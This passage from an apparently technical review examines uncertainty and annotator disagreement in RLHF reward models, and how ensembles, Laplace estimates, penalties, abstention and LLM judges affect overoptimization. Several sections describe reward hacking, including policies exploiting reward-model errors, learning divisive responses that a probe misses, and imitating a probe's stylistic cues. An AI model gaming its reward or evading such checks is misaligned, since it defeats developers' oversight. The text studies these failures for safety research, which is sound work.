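H = λI + Σ σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)) dᵢdᵢᵀ.

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two hidden states in training pair i, and mᵢ is the pair's margin. The standard deviation is √(hᵀH⁻¹h) for a new response's score and √(dᵀH⁻¹d) for the margin of a new pair with difference d.

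The factor σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)) is 0.25 when the margin is 0 and about 0.045 when it is 3. A training pair with a margin of 0 therefore reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs more than five times as much as a pair with a margin of 3. If the margin is 0 because people are evenly divided, their disagreement reduces the uncertainty about the model's weights. *RewardUQ* omits this factor to save computation, so the votes have no effect on u in its version.

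The variance dᵀH⁻¹d has the same form as dᵀΣd, the earlier expression for how much preferences vary among people who weigh qualities differently. For any set of linear heads on one hidden state, the variance of the margins is dᵀΣd, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. In an ordinary ensemble, Σ reflects uncertainty about a single set of weights that everyone is assumed to share, and it shrinks as data accumulate. If each head instead represents a different person, Σ reflects how much people differ, and more data would let us estimate it more accurately but would not shrink it.

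### Splitting the variance in two

The law of total variance makes the distinction precise. Let Y be 1 if a random annotator prefers A to B and 0 otherwise, and let p_k = σ(m_k) be the probability that head k predicts for A. If all heads count equally,

variance of Y = variance of p_k across heads + average of p_k(1 − p_k).

*RewardUQ* follows the usual interpretation, in which the first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is aleatoric. Whether this interpretation holds depends on how the heads were trained, as three two-head ensembles illustrate.

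| What the heads learned from | Margins | Variance across heads | Average within heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pooled labels, split 50–50 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The labels of two opposed groups, one group per head | 2 and −2 | 0.145 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| The same labels, with no similar pairs among them | 2 and −2 | 0.145 | 0.105 | 0.25 |

In the first row, annotators are divided, but both heads learn to predict an even split, so their predictions match. The split shows up only in the second term, as it would for a single reward model with a margin of zero.

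Each head in the second row learned from one group, and the spread across heads shows the division between groups. On the earlier scale from −1 to 1, the variance of 0.145 corresponds to a τ of 0.58. This variance would usually be classified as epistemic, although no amount of additional data would remove it.

The heads in the third row give different outputs only because they started from different weights. The numbers are identical to those in the second row, so we can't tell from the variance alone whether annotators disagree or the model lacks data. Adding labeled pairs of the same kind would distinguish the two cases, because the variance would shrink only in the third row.

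If each head trains on a random sample of the data, every sample mixes the two groups, so the situation in the second row does not arise. Suppose each head learns from its own random draw of 100 labels for nearly identical pairs on which people split evenly. The heads' margins will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With 10,000 labels per head, the standard deviation falls to 0.02.

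With 100 labels per head, the margin has a standard deviation of about 0.46 for pairs with a 95–5 split, so margins vary more where people nearly agree. Predicted probabilities vary less there, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for 95–5 splits and 0.05 for even splits. *RewardUQ* measures the spread of scores, while *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) measures the spread of probabilities. The correlation between an ensemble's spread and human disagreement could therefore change sign with the choice of scale, even if no head had learned anything about who disagrees with whom.

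Some models try to represent both kinds of uncertainty at once. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the hidden state with a random vector whose distribution depends on the response, and the reward head with random weights that all responses share. They attribute the vector's randomness to ambiguity in human preferences and the weights' randomness to the model's own uncertainty. But the model learns both from ordinary comparisons, and Saravanan and colleagues' argument implies that such votes can't show how much of a split comes from differences between people. The attribution is therefore an assumption built into the model's design, not something its developers measured.

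*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses separate data to measure each source of uncertainty. It measures the lack of data by the spread among several networks that estimate an action's long-run reward, and disagreement by the spread among several annotations of the same action. This requires repeated annotations for each action, but the new responses that a policy generates during training have no annotations.

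### Does the spread track errors or divided votes?

An ensemble can be a poor measure even of missing data. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on a large set of human comparisons of summaries and used it as an artificial annotator. They sampled labels from its predicted probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and checked whether the ensembles' spread was larger where their predictions were further from the annotator's. Because they knew the true probability for every pair, they could count a 50% prediction as correct when the true probability was also 50%.

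The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. This concern would be greater for small heads that share one frozen hidden state. If the hidden state doesn't distinguish a sound proof from a flawed one, all heads will make the same mistake and u will be low.

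They also used the spread to choose which real comparisons to label, but this worked no better than choosing at random. Choosing pairs with predictions near 50% was no better than random either. They attribute the second failure to the randomness of human labels, which varies greatly from pair to pair and can outweigh the model's lack of knowledge. A prediction may be near 50% because people are divided on the pair, in which case more labels would teach the model little.

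None of these tests compares the spread with the votes of several people. Singh and Pakrashi (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* They trained eight models from three families on photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10H, with 51 human labels per test image) and on facial expressions (FER+, with up to ten).

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
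|---|---|---|
| Images on which people were divided | 64% | 72% |
| All eight models agreed, where people were unanimous | 93% | 81% |
| All eight models agreed, where people were divided | 78% | 46% |

The models disagreed more often where people did, so their spread contained some information about human disagreement. But for photographs, it missed more than three quarters of the images that divided people. Singh and Pakrashi also correlated the uncertainty of single models with the entropy of the human votes and found rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.55. Combining the models improved these correlations only modestly.

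The figures for photographs partly reflect a strict definition, which counts an image as divided if even one of its 51 votes differs from the rest. If each person clicked the wrong label 1% of the time, 40% of the images would be divided even if everyone saw the same thing. The facial expressions are closer to preference data, since people can sincerely disagree about whether a face looks sad or neutral. The eight models still agreed on almost half of the divided images of faces. Reward models may behave differently, but this result fits the arithmetic above, in which models trained on the same labels tend to agree even where annotators disagree.

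### Reward functions that vote like annotators

Developers can instead train an ensemble to represent a population. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a set of weighted reward functions that together reproduce the split among annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between these two shares.

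The paper proves that the number of reward functions needed for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Random sampling makes this plausible. If k reward functions match the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the share that scores A higher varies around the true share with a variance of at most 0.25/k. With 25 functions, the average squared error is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

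Another theorem limits the total weight of reward functions with extreme views and shows that developers can remove them without losing too much calibration. But a function counts as extreme only if its rate of disagreement with people is more than twice that of the best possible function, plus an allowance for calibration error. In MultiPref, the majority on a pair gets 63% of the votes on average, so the best possible function disagrees with 37% of votes and an extreme one would have to disagree with more than 74%. Even a function that always sided with the minority would disagree with only 63%, so no function would count as extreme on this dataset.

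The method doesn't require a record of who cast which vote, but in practice it requires several votes per pair, and the experiments used only datasets that have them. In theory, one vote per pair would be enough, because the noise from having few annotators adds the same constant to every ensemble's expected error. But with four annotators and a true 50–50 split, this constant is already 0.0625, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to make errors.

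The theory also assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference on every pair. If everyone instead picks A seven times in ten through inattention, a calibrated ensemble will still put 70% of its weight on reward functions that always prefer A and the rest on ones that always prefer B, so it represents label noise as disagreement between people with fixed preferences. The ensemble also doesn't identify which preferences the same people hold. If people split evenly over a short and a long answer to one question and over a formal and a casual answer to another, those who prefer the short answer may or may not be those who prefer the formal one. Ensembles that represent either case can match the votes perfectly. The paper acknowledges that infinitely many populations fit the same vote shares and aims only to find one of them.

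To build an ensemble, the researchers trained one reward model on the vote shares. They trained the next on the errors that remained, adjusted all the weights, and repeated this until they had eight models. They tested the method on held-out prompts from four datasets, three of which (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and the Reddit summaries) contain repeated human votes. On all four, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single reward function.

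That baseline is weaker than it sounds because it must put the whole vote on one response. If the majority's share is q, the baseline's squared error is (1 − q)². Predicting 50–50 for every pair gives an error of (q − 0.5)², which is smaller by 0.75 − q, so its average error is lower whenever the average majority share is below 75%. That share is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so if the held-out pairs are similar, predicting 50–50 would also beat the baseline on both datasets, even though it ignores the responses. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary reward model trained on individual votes, whose margin can represent any vote share.

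According to the paper, everything below the ensemble's new reward heads stays frozen. If this is literally true, the eight reward functions are eight directions in the hidden state of one language model. Together they can represent disagreement that a single linear probe on h_A − h_B cannot. For example, if two heads have opposite weights for length, one will always score the short answer higher and the other the long answer, whichever comes first. But the network was an instruction-trained language model, so the ensemble's success would not show that the same directions survive reward training.

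Among the reward-model ensembles and distance estimates discussed here, this is the only one its developers tested against repeated human votes. Wang and colleagues also tested their diffusion model this way, but it predicts a distribution directly. Neither study checked whether the same person would vote the same way again.

### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty: small heads on a shared hidden state, LoRA adapters, dropout, and a linear head with the Laplace approximation. The researchers trained models with each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each. They started from either general Qwen3 language models or Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models further trained on 26 million preference pairs.

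Each method gives a response an interval, r ± cu, where c is a constant. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main metric rewards confident predictions when they are right and penalizes them when they are wrong:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the shares of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the shares that are confidently right and confidently wrong. A model that is right on 80% of pairs, confidently right on 50% and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46. The researchers also checked calibration, by comparing predicted probabilities and their upper and lower bounds with how often the predictions were right.

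The Laplace method had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads scored higher on one of the three datasets. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the method. The two methods that use a frozen hidden state did much better when they started with a reward model. With a general language model, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

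These results show which estimates help predict the preferred response in RewardBench, where each pair has one correct answer and no record of divided votes. The metric also can't separate disagreement from missing data. Two intervals overlap if the scores are close or if u is large, so a pair on which people split evenly and a pair unlike anything in the training data can both count as unconfident. If the benchmark included repeated votes, researchers could test whether u differs between contested and uncontested pairs with equal margins.

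### One formula for several penalties

Researchers have proposed several rules for scoring responses with an uncertainty estimate, usually to lower the scores of doubtful ones. One rule uses the ensemble's average score and ignores the spread. Another uses the lowest score from any member, and a third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula.

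They treat the reward r of a response as a random quantity and imagine an opponent who can make low rewards more probable. The opponent pays a cost of β for each unit by which the new distribution diverges from the original. In the worst case, the response is worth

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the original distribution. If β is very large, the opponent can change almost nothing and r̃ is the ordinary average. If β is close to zero, changes cost almost nothing and r̃ is the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the formula becomes exactly μ − s²/(2β).

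Suppose eight of ten heads give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance 2.56. With β = 1, the exact formula gives −0.46 and the version for normal distributions −0.08. With β = 0.25, they give −1.6 and −3.9. The −3.9 is lower than any head's score because a normal distribution has a long tail that includes rewards below −2, which none of the ten heads gave.

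Hahami and colleagues also point out that a small ensemble estimates its variance poorly. For normally distributed scores from K heads, the relative error of the variance is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% with five heads and 47% with ten. They still recommend the normal version of the formula because the exact one is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. Their paper is theoretical and tests none of the estimates on human labels.

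The variance is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty, but the formula doesn't require this. If the ten scores came from ten equally large groups of people instead of ten heads, the calculation would be the same, and the score of a response that eight groups like and two dislike would fall from 1.2 to −0.46. Lowering the score guards against reward model error when the heads lack data, but when people disagree, the score may already be an accurate average, and lowering it gives the people who dislike the response more influence than their numbers would.

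## Using disagreement and uncertainty signals during optimization

When a detector flags a reward as doubtful, developers can drop the response from training, lower its score, decline to choose between responses, or get a second opinion. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly with signals that measure how unfamiliar a response is to the reward model. Only a few experiments have used estimates of how much annotators disagree.

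### Dropping doubtful responses

Huo and colleagues used hidden states to decide which responses a policy should learn from. For each of the six qualities in MRMBench, they clustered the hidden states of 1,000 labeled responses and computed each cluster's center. During reinforcement learning, they measured the distance from each new response's hidden state to the nearest center. If the distance exceeded 140, they left the response out of the update.

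The policy trained with the distance filter won 62.5% of its comparisons, against 57.3% for a policy trained on every response and 54.3% for one trained after randomly dropping the same number of responses.

Random dropping serves as a control because dropping responses reduces the amount of training, which can by itself reduce overoptimization. It did slightly worse than ordinary training, so the improvement to 62.5% apparently came from using the hidden states to choose which responses to drop. However, the win rates come from a single training run per method. If the test used all 805 prompts in the AlpacaEval benchmark, the 5.2-point gap over ordinary training has a margin of error of about 5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The 8.2-point gap over random dropping is less likely to be due to chance.

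The filter measures how unfamiliar a response is, not how much annotators disagree about it. Harmful responses have cluster centers too, so a typical harmful response passes. The divisive joke would also pass if the labeled data contained many jokes like it. Because the centers come from MRMBench's data instead of the reward model's training data, the filter may drop responses that the reward model scores reliably. A filter based on length would be another useful control, since unusually long responses may well lie far from every center.

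### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Most researchers have lowered doubtful scores instead of dropping the responses. Hahami and colleagues summarize the early work. In 2023, Gao and colleagues compared the score that a policy was optimizing with the score from a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. The two scores diverged as training went on, a problem known as overoptimization. Coste and colleagues then reduced it by penalizing responses on which an ensemble of reward models gave different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found similar benefits for reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection, but also found that the members of an ensemble can share errors. If five reward models all overrate long answers, they will give a padded answer similar high scores, and the penalty will be close to zero.

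Zhang, Ton and colleagues replaced the ensemble with an estimate of how far a response's hidden state lies from the training data. Subtracting this estimate from each score produced a summarization policy that beat one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in 50% of comparisons and lost in 30%. It also beat a policy trained with a penalty from three smaller reward models by 64% to 26%.

They argue, however, that penalizing every response separately is too pessimistic. Suppose two responses have the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the data only show that the reward head's second weight is between −1 and 1. The first response's reward is lowest when this weight is −1, and the second's when it is 1, so separate penalties lower each reward by 1. But the weight can't have both values at once, and a policy that writes the two responses equally often gets the same average reward whatever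 the weight is.

Their method, AdvPO, therefore searches for the single set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, relative to a set of reference responses. On summaries, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 75% to 18%. The reference responses account for much of this lead, which narrowed to 55% to 39% when the ordinary method used them too.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalized unusual responses during best-of-N selection. They trained a small network to predict a frozen reward model's hidden states on typical responses, then subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score, because a large error indicates an unusual response. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy with the score alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it was 81.1% with 512 candidates. When the small network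 instead learned to predict a random network's outputs, accuracy never exceeded 75% with that many candidates, so the reward model's hidden states contributed useful information.

But choosing the most predictable response and ignoring the score did almost as well, at 80.3%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks unlike the math problems, this method reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the penalized score and 1.7% for the score alone. The penalty seems to have helped largely by overriding a bad score. Math problems have a right answer, and a policy's typical answers are often right, but its most typical response to a request for a joke would probably be dull.

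*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses the uncertainty of rewards to change how strongly each response affects training. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the spread within the group. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 therefore lead to the same update as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, even if the small differences are errors. Reweighting these updates according to uncertainty reduced reward hacking in tests on three datasets. The policy learns less from an uncertain response but isn't pushed away from it, as it would be if a penalty were subtracted from the reward.

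Duan and colleagues also report less overoptimization with their Bayesian reward model. But their model computes the reward from different features, so the improvement may not come from its uncertainty estimates.

### Lower bounds and abstention

With a distributional reward model, developers can rank responses by the lower bound

μ − λσ,

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.4, response A has a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 1.5, and response B has a mean of 1.6 and a spread of 0.2. A's lower bound is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and B's is 1.6 − 0.08 = 1.52, so B wins despite its lower mean. A would win if λ were below about 0.31.

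Wang and colleagues tried this rule on their diffusion reward model, also with λ = 0.4. It improved best-of-N selection in all nine settings they report, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. With 32 candidates on tasks with checkable answers, accuracy rose from 57.64% to 57.80%, about one more correct choice in 600. The nine settings probably share many prompts and candidates, so their results are not independent.

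Abstaining made a larger difference. When the model made no choice on the 30% of pairs where it was least certain, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose by 1 to 7 points. On pairs that test helpfulness, it rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. These figures imply the model was right on about 64% of the excluded helpfulness pairs, which is still better than guessing. Abstaining would therefore help only if developers had a more accurate way to decide those pairs.

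Abstaining at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average, so the model's uncertainty does help to predict errors. But the predicted spread may not be the reason. For each pair, Wang and colleagues estimated the probability that a reward sampled for one response exceeds a reward sampled for the other, and abstained when this was closest to 50%. That can happen because the distributions are wide or because their means are nearly equal. An ordinary reward model can also abstain when the margin between its two rewards is small, and comparing the two models would show how much the predicted spread adds.

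Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with the diffusion model as its reward. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two ordinary reward models, FsfairX and ArmoRM, and 59.4 for the starting model. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the three trained policies scored 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0 respectively. The reward was presumably the mean of the sampled rewards, the default in their method. If so, the experiment shows that the diffusion model's average scores are useful for training, but it doesn't test a penalty on the spread.

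### Penalizing disagreement when choosing a response

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses human disagreement more directly. It chooses among responses that a language model has already written, without retraining the model. The basic rule ranks the responses by the same worst-case formula that Hahami and colleagues derive, applied to a set of ratings for each response. A variant, DARC-ε, keeps all responses whose value is within ε of the best, then picks the one with the smallest spread.

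The ratings can come from several people. When no such ratings are available, Zou and colleagues rewrite each response several times in the same style and measure how much a reward model's score varies across the versions. This adds only 1.5% to 3.2% to the total response time and doesn't require access to hidden states.

They tested this proxy against the spread of human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.65, falling to 0.41 after they controlled for average score and length. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the proxy's top 100, compared with 20 expected by chance. They also report a Kendall rank correlation of 0.31, which would usually accompany an ordinary rank correlation of about 0.46, so the relationship may be weaker than 0.65 suggests. Rewrites that keep a response's style could miss disputes about length, so Zou and colleagues also test rewrites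 that change verbosity and formatting.

People then rated the responses that different methods selected for MT-Bench prompts. The table shows the average rating and the spread among raters, both for all prompts and for the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement. The unfamiliarity penalty comes from Yu and colleagues.

| Selection method | Average, all prompts | Spread, all prompts | Average, most contested | Spread, most contested |
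|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean score | 7.56 | 0.67 | 7.62 | 1.00 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 7.73 | 0.64 | 7.88 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliarity penalty | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.81 | 0.85 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 8.34 | 0.65 |

DARC-ε helped most on the prompts that people disagreed about most. On the 100 most contested prompts, its response beat the response with the highest mean score 51 times and lost 4 times. On the 100 least contested prompts, the two tied 80 times.

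It is surprising that the average rating rose. If the mean scores had been accurate, choosing the response with the highest score would already have given the highest average rating, and penalizing spread could only have lowered it. The mean scores must therefore have contained errors. They were apparently too high for contested responses, so a large spread in this test was a sign of an unreliable score.

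The reason may be a lack of ratings. With five raters and a standard deviation of 1, an average rating has a standard error of about 0.45. In the setup that Zou and colleagues describe for human ratings, one group of annotators rates the candidates, each method uses those ratings to select responses, and a second group evaluates the selected responses. If they followed this setup here, the results support the selection rule but don't test the proxy. Collecting more ratings from the first group might then remove much of the advantage.

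Part of the drop in spread on contested prompts would have happened anyway. Zou and colleagues identified prompts as contested when the response with the highest mean score had a high spread, so almost any other response would tend to have a lower spread. Choosing another candidate at random would show how large this effect is. Zou and colleagues describe the proxy as a way to screen prompts, not a calibrated measure of disagreement.

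### Asking a stronger judge or a person

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a preference model that reads both responses together. They used its hidden state for each pair to estimate how far the pair lies from the training data. If the estimated distance was above a threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which chose a winner or called a tie.

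RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect subtle errors despite misleading differences in style. Sending 44% of its pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 77.1%, and sending all of them raised it to 88.1%.

The benefit during reinforcement learning was smaller. When about 18% of pairs went to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 28.5% for random selection and 28.1% without a judge. When a smaller share of pairs went to the judge at random, the policy won 26.5% to 27.7%, which is less than without a judge. A stronger judge should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the effect.

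Xu and colleagues select pairs by epistemic uncertainty because they expect a judge to be of little help when the uncertainty comes from human preferences. A judge could even do harm in that case, because language models acting as judges usually pick a winner on contested pairs. Xu and colleagues convert that verdict into a predicted probability close to 0 or 1, so a pair that divides people evenly could produce one of the strongest training signals.

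*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research agenda, proposes that an AI judge should ask for guidance when needed. To know when to ask, the judge needs calibrated uncertainty about what the most reliable available oversight would conclude. For a question of fact, that oversight might come from an expert. But when people differ in taste, even a very capable judge can only predict how their opinions will split.

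Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators as well. Separating lasting differences from noise would be expensive because it would take three answers per pair, two of them from the same person. In the training run where 18% of pairs (21,363) went to the judge, this would require about 64,000 human answers.

### Is a contested reward an unreliable one?

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* relies on the premise that the expected error of a reward has an upper limit that rises with the spread among annotators. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated control tasks with three artificial annotators, but these tests cannot show whether the premise holds for people who want different things.

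Whether it holds depends on where the spread comes from. Suppose everyone would agree about the true reward of response A from the earlier example, but the model's estimate of 2.0 has a standard error of 1.5. Suppose also that true rewards follow a normal distribution across responses, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A high score with a large possible error is then likely to be an overestimate. The best estimate of the true reward is

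1 + (score − 1) / (1 + s²),

where s is the standard error. This gives 1.31 for A and, with a standard error of 0.2, 1.58 for B. The penalty was right to choose B. Best-of-N selection makes such corrections especially important because it searches many candidates for the highest score and so tends to find overestimates.

Now suppose the spread comes from a real division among users. Half give A a reward of 3.5 and half give it 0.5, which also makes a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the model has predicted this correctly, there is no error to correct, but the penalty still leads to choosing B, which everyone rates at about 1.6. This lowers the average reward by 0.4. Users who like A lose 1.9 points, and the others gain 1.1. A policy trained this way on many prompts would probably become bland, because the penalty would keep replacing responses that some users value highly with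 ones that everyone finds acceptable.

The spread in ratings may also be label noise from careless annotators, in which case the average of many ratings can still be accurate. Zou and colleagues derive a penalty to guard against estimation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of ratings n grows, so it is a tenth as large with 400 ratings per response as with four. A penalty that stays the same regardless of the number of ratings reflects an aversion to disagreement itself rather than a correction for estimation error.

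Developers might want such an aversion, to protect the users who would get only 0.5 from A. But the standard deviation is poorly suited to this because it treats unusually high ratings the same as unusually low ones. Suppose every user rates an answer 1.6, and adding a sentence would raise the rating to 6.1 for 10% of users without affecting anyone else. The mean rises to 2.05 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.35, so with λ = 0.4 the lower bound falls from 1.6 to 1.51, and the rule rejects the sentence even though it harms nobody. With this λ, the rule rejects any such improvement that benefits fewer than about 14% of users, however much they gain.

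The worst-case formula behind DARC's basic rule doesn't have this flaw, because raising one person's rating can only raise the result. DARC-ε can reintroduce the flaw when it picks the candidate with the smallest spread among those of similar value.

The lower bound also fails in the college-application chatbot example. Mentioning the Pell Grant raises average utility by 1.2 points, but the standard deviation is 4.4, so the lower bound is −0.56 and the chatbot leaves the information out. A majority vote would also leave it out, so the penalty cancels the benefit of predicting everyone's utility correctly.

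### Personalizing, asking and setting rules

When people's tastes differ in lasting ways, developers can give different users different responses. Giving A to the users who prefer it and B to the rest yields an average reward of 2.55, compared with 2.0 if everyone gets A and 1.6 if everyone gets B. But the system has to guess which response each user prefers, and personalization beats giving everyone A only if more than about 63% of the guesses are right. Users could also state some preferences directly, such as answer length.

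When annotators disagree because a prompt is vague, the model can reply with a clarifying question. In the PostgreSQL example, the question could be whether the user wants an introduction or a working command prompt. Frequent questions would annoy users, so clarifying makes sense mainly when the possible answers differ a lot.

Disputes about safety are harder to settle by matching each user's wishes, because some people may object to a response that another user receives. A penalty on spread decides these cases without anyone having chosen the outcome. Developers can instead write down which requests the model should refuse and train it to follow that policy. People will still disagree with the policy, but they can see it and argue for changing it.

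Developers can't tell from a spread of 1.5 which of these responses is appropriate. Saravanan and colleagues had to repeat questions and offer a "no preference" option to tell such cases apart. A probe trained on ordinary votes would therefore at best find the pairs for which developers should collect this extra information.

### Does the signal last during training?

A probe learns from responses that existed before the policy was optimized. During optimization, the policy starts producing new kinds of responses, for which the probe may be less accurate. If the probe's output is also part of the reward, training favors responses that exploit its mistakes.

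The linear case shows why a penalty gives no special protection. If the score is w · h and a probe estimates a response's contestedness as v · h, the penalized reward is

w · h − λ(v · h) = (w − λv) · h.

This is another linear reward head on the same hidden state, and a policy can overoptimize it like the original. The policy may learn to produce responses that divide people but that the probe rates as uncontroversial.

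Even a good probe can fail under strong selection. Suppose 10% of a policy's responses are divisive and score higher than all the others, and a probe catches 80% of them. The divisive responses it misses, 2% of all responses, keep their high scores. In best-of-16 selection, a divisive response wins 81% of the time without the probe and 28% of the time with it. With 512 candidates, the probe almost always misses at least one divisive response, so a divisive response wins nearly every time. Reinforcement learning can worsen the problem by teaching the policy to write more of the responses that the probe misses.

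Dropping flagged responses doesn't directly teach the policy to avoid triggering the probe, because the policy learns nothing from those responses. But it still learns from high-scoring divisive responses that the probe misses, so these can become more common.

A Stanford course project provides small-scale evidence that using a probe's output as a reward can make a model worse. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe to detect correct answers to arithmetic puzzles from a small language model's hidden states. The probe was very good at choosing among finished answers. But when they trained the model with the probe's output as the reward, the model's accuracy collapsed because it learned to imitate stylistic features that the probe associated with correct answers.

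That probe read the hidden states of the model being trained, so training could change them directly. A policy can influence a frozen reward model's hidden states only through the text it writes. This probably makes a probe on a reward model harder to exploit, but the policy can still change the style of its text, so the same kind of failure remains possible.

The experiments by Zhang, Ton and colleagues are more encouraging. The estimated uncertainty of the policy's responses stayed stable under AdvPO but rose sharply under ordinary reinforcement learning. The gold reward also stayed high under AdvPO, which suggests that the responses were still good and that the policy had not merely learned to exploit flaws in the estimate. But the estimate measured how far responses were from the training data rather than how much annotators disagreed about them.

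For a probe that detects human disagreement, the corresponding check would be to collect new human votes on the policy's latest responses. Developers could do this at intervals and retrain the probe when its accuracy drops. With 100 contested and 100 uncontested pairs, an AUROC of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.08, which is small enough to detect whether the probe has dropped to chance (0.5).

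Developers could also keep the probe out of the reward and use it only to select responses for people to review. Training would then not directly reward the policy for fooling the probe. To find out what the probe misses, reviewers would also need to see a random sample of the responses it doesn't flag.
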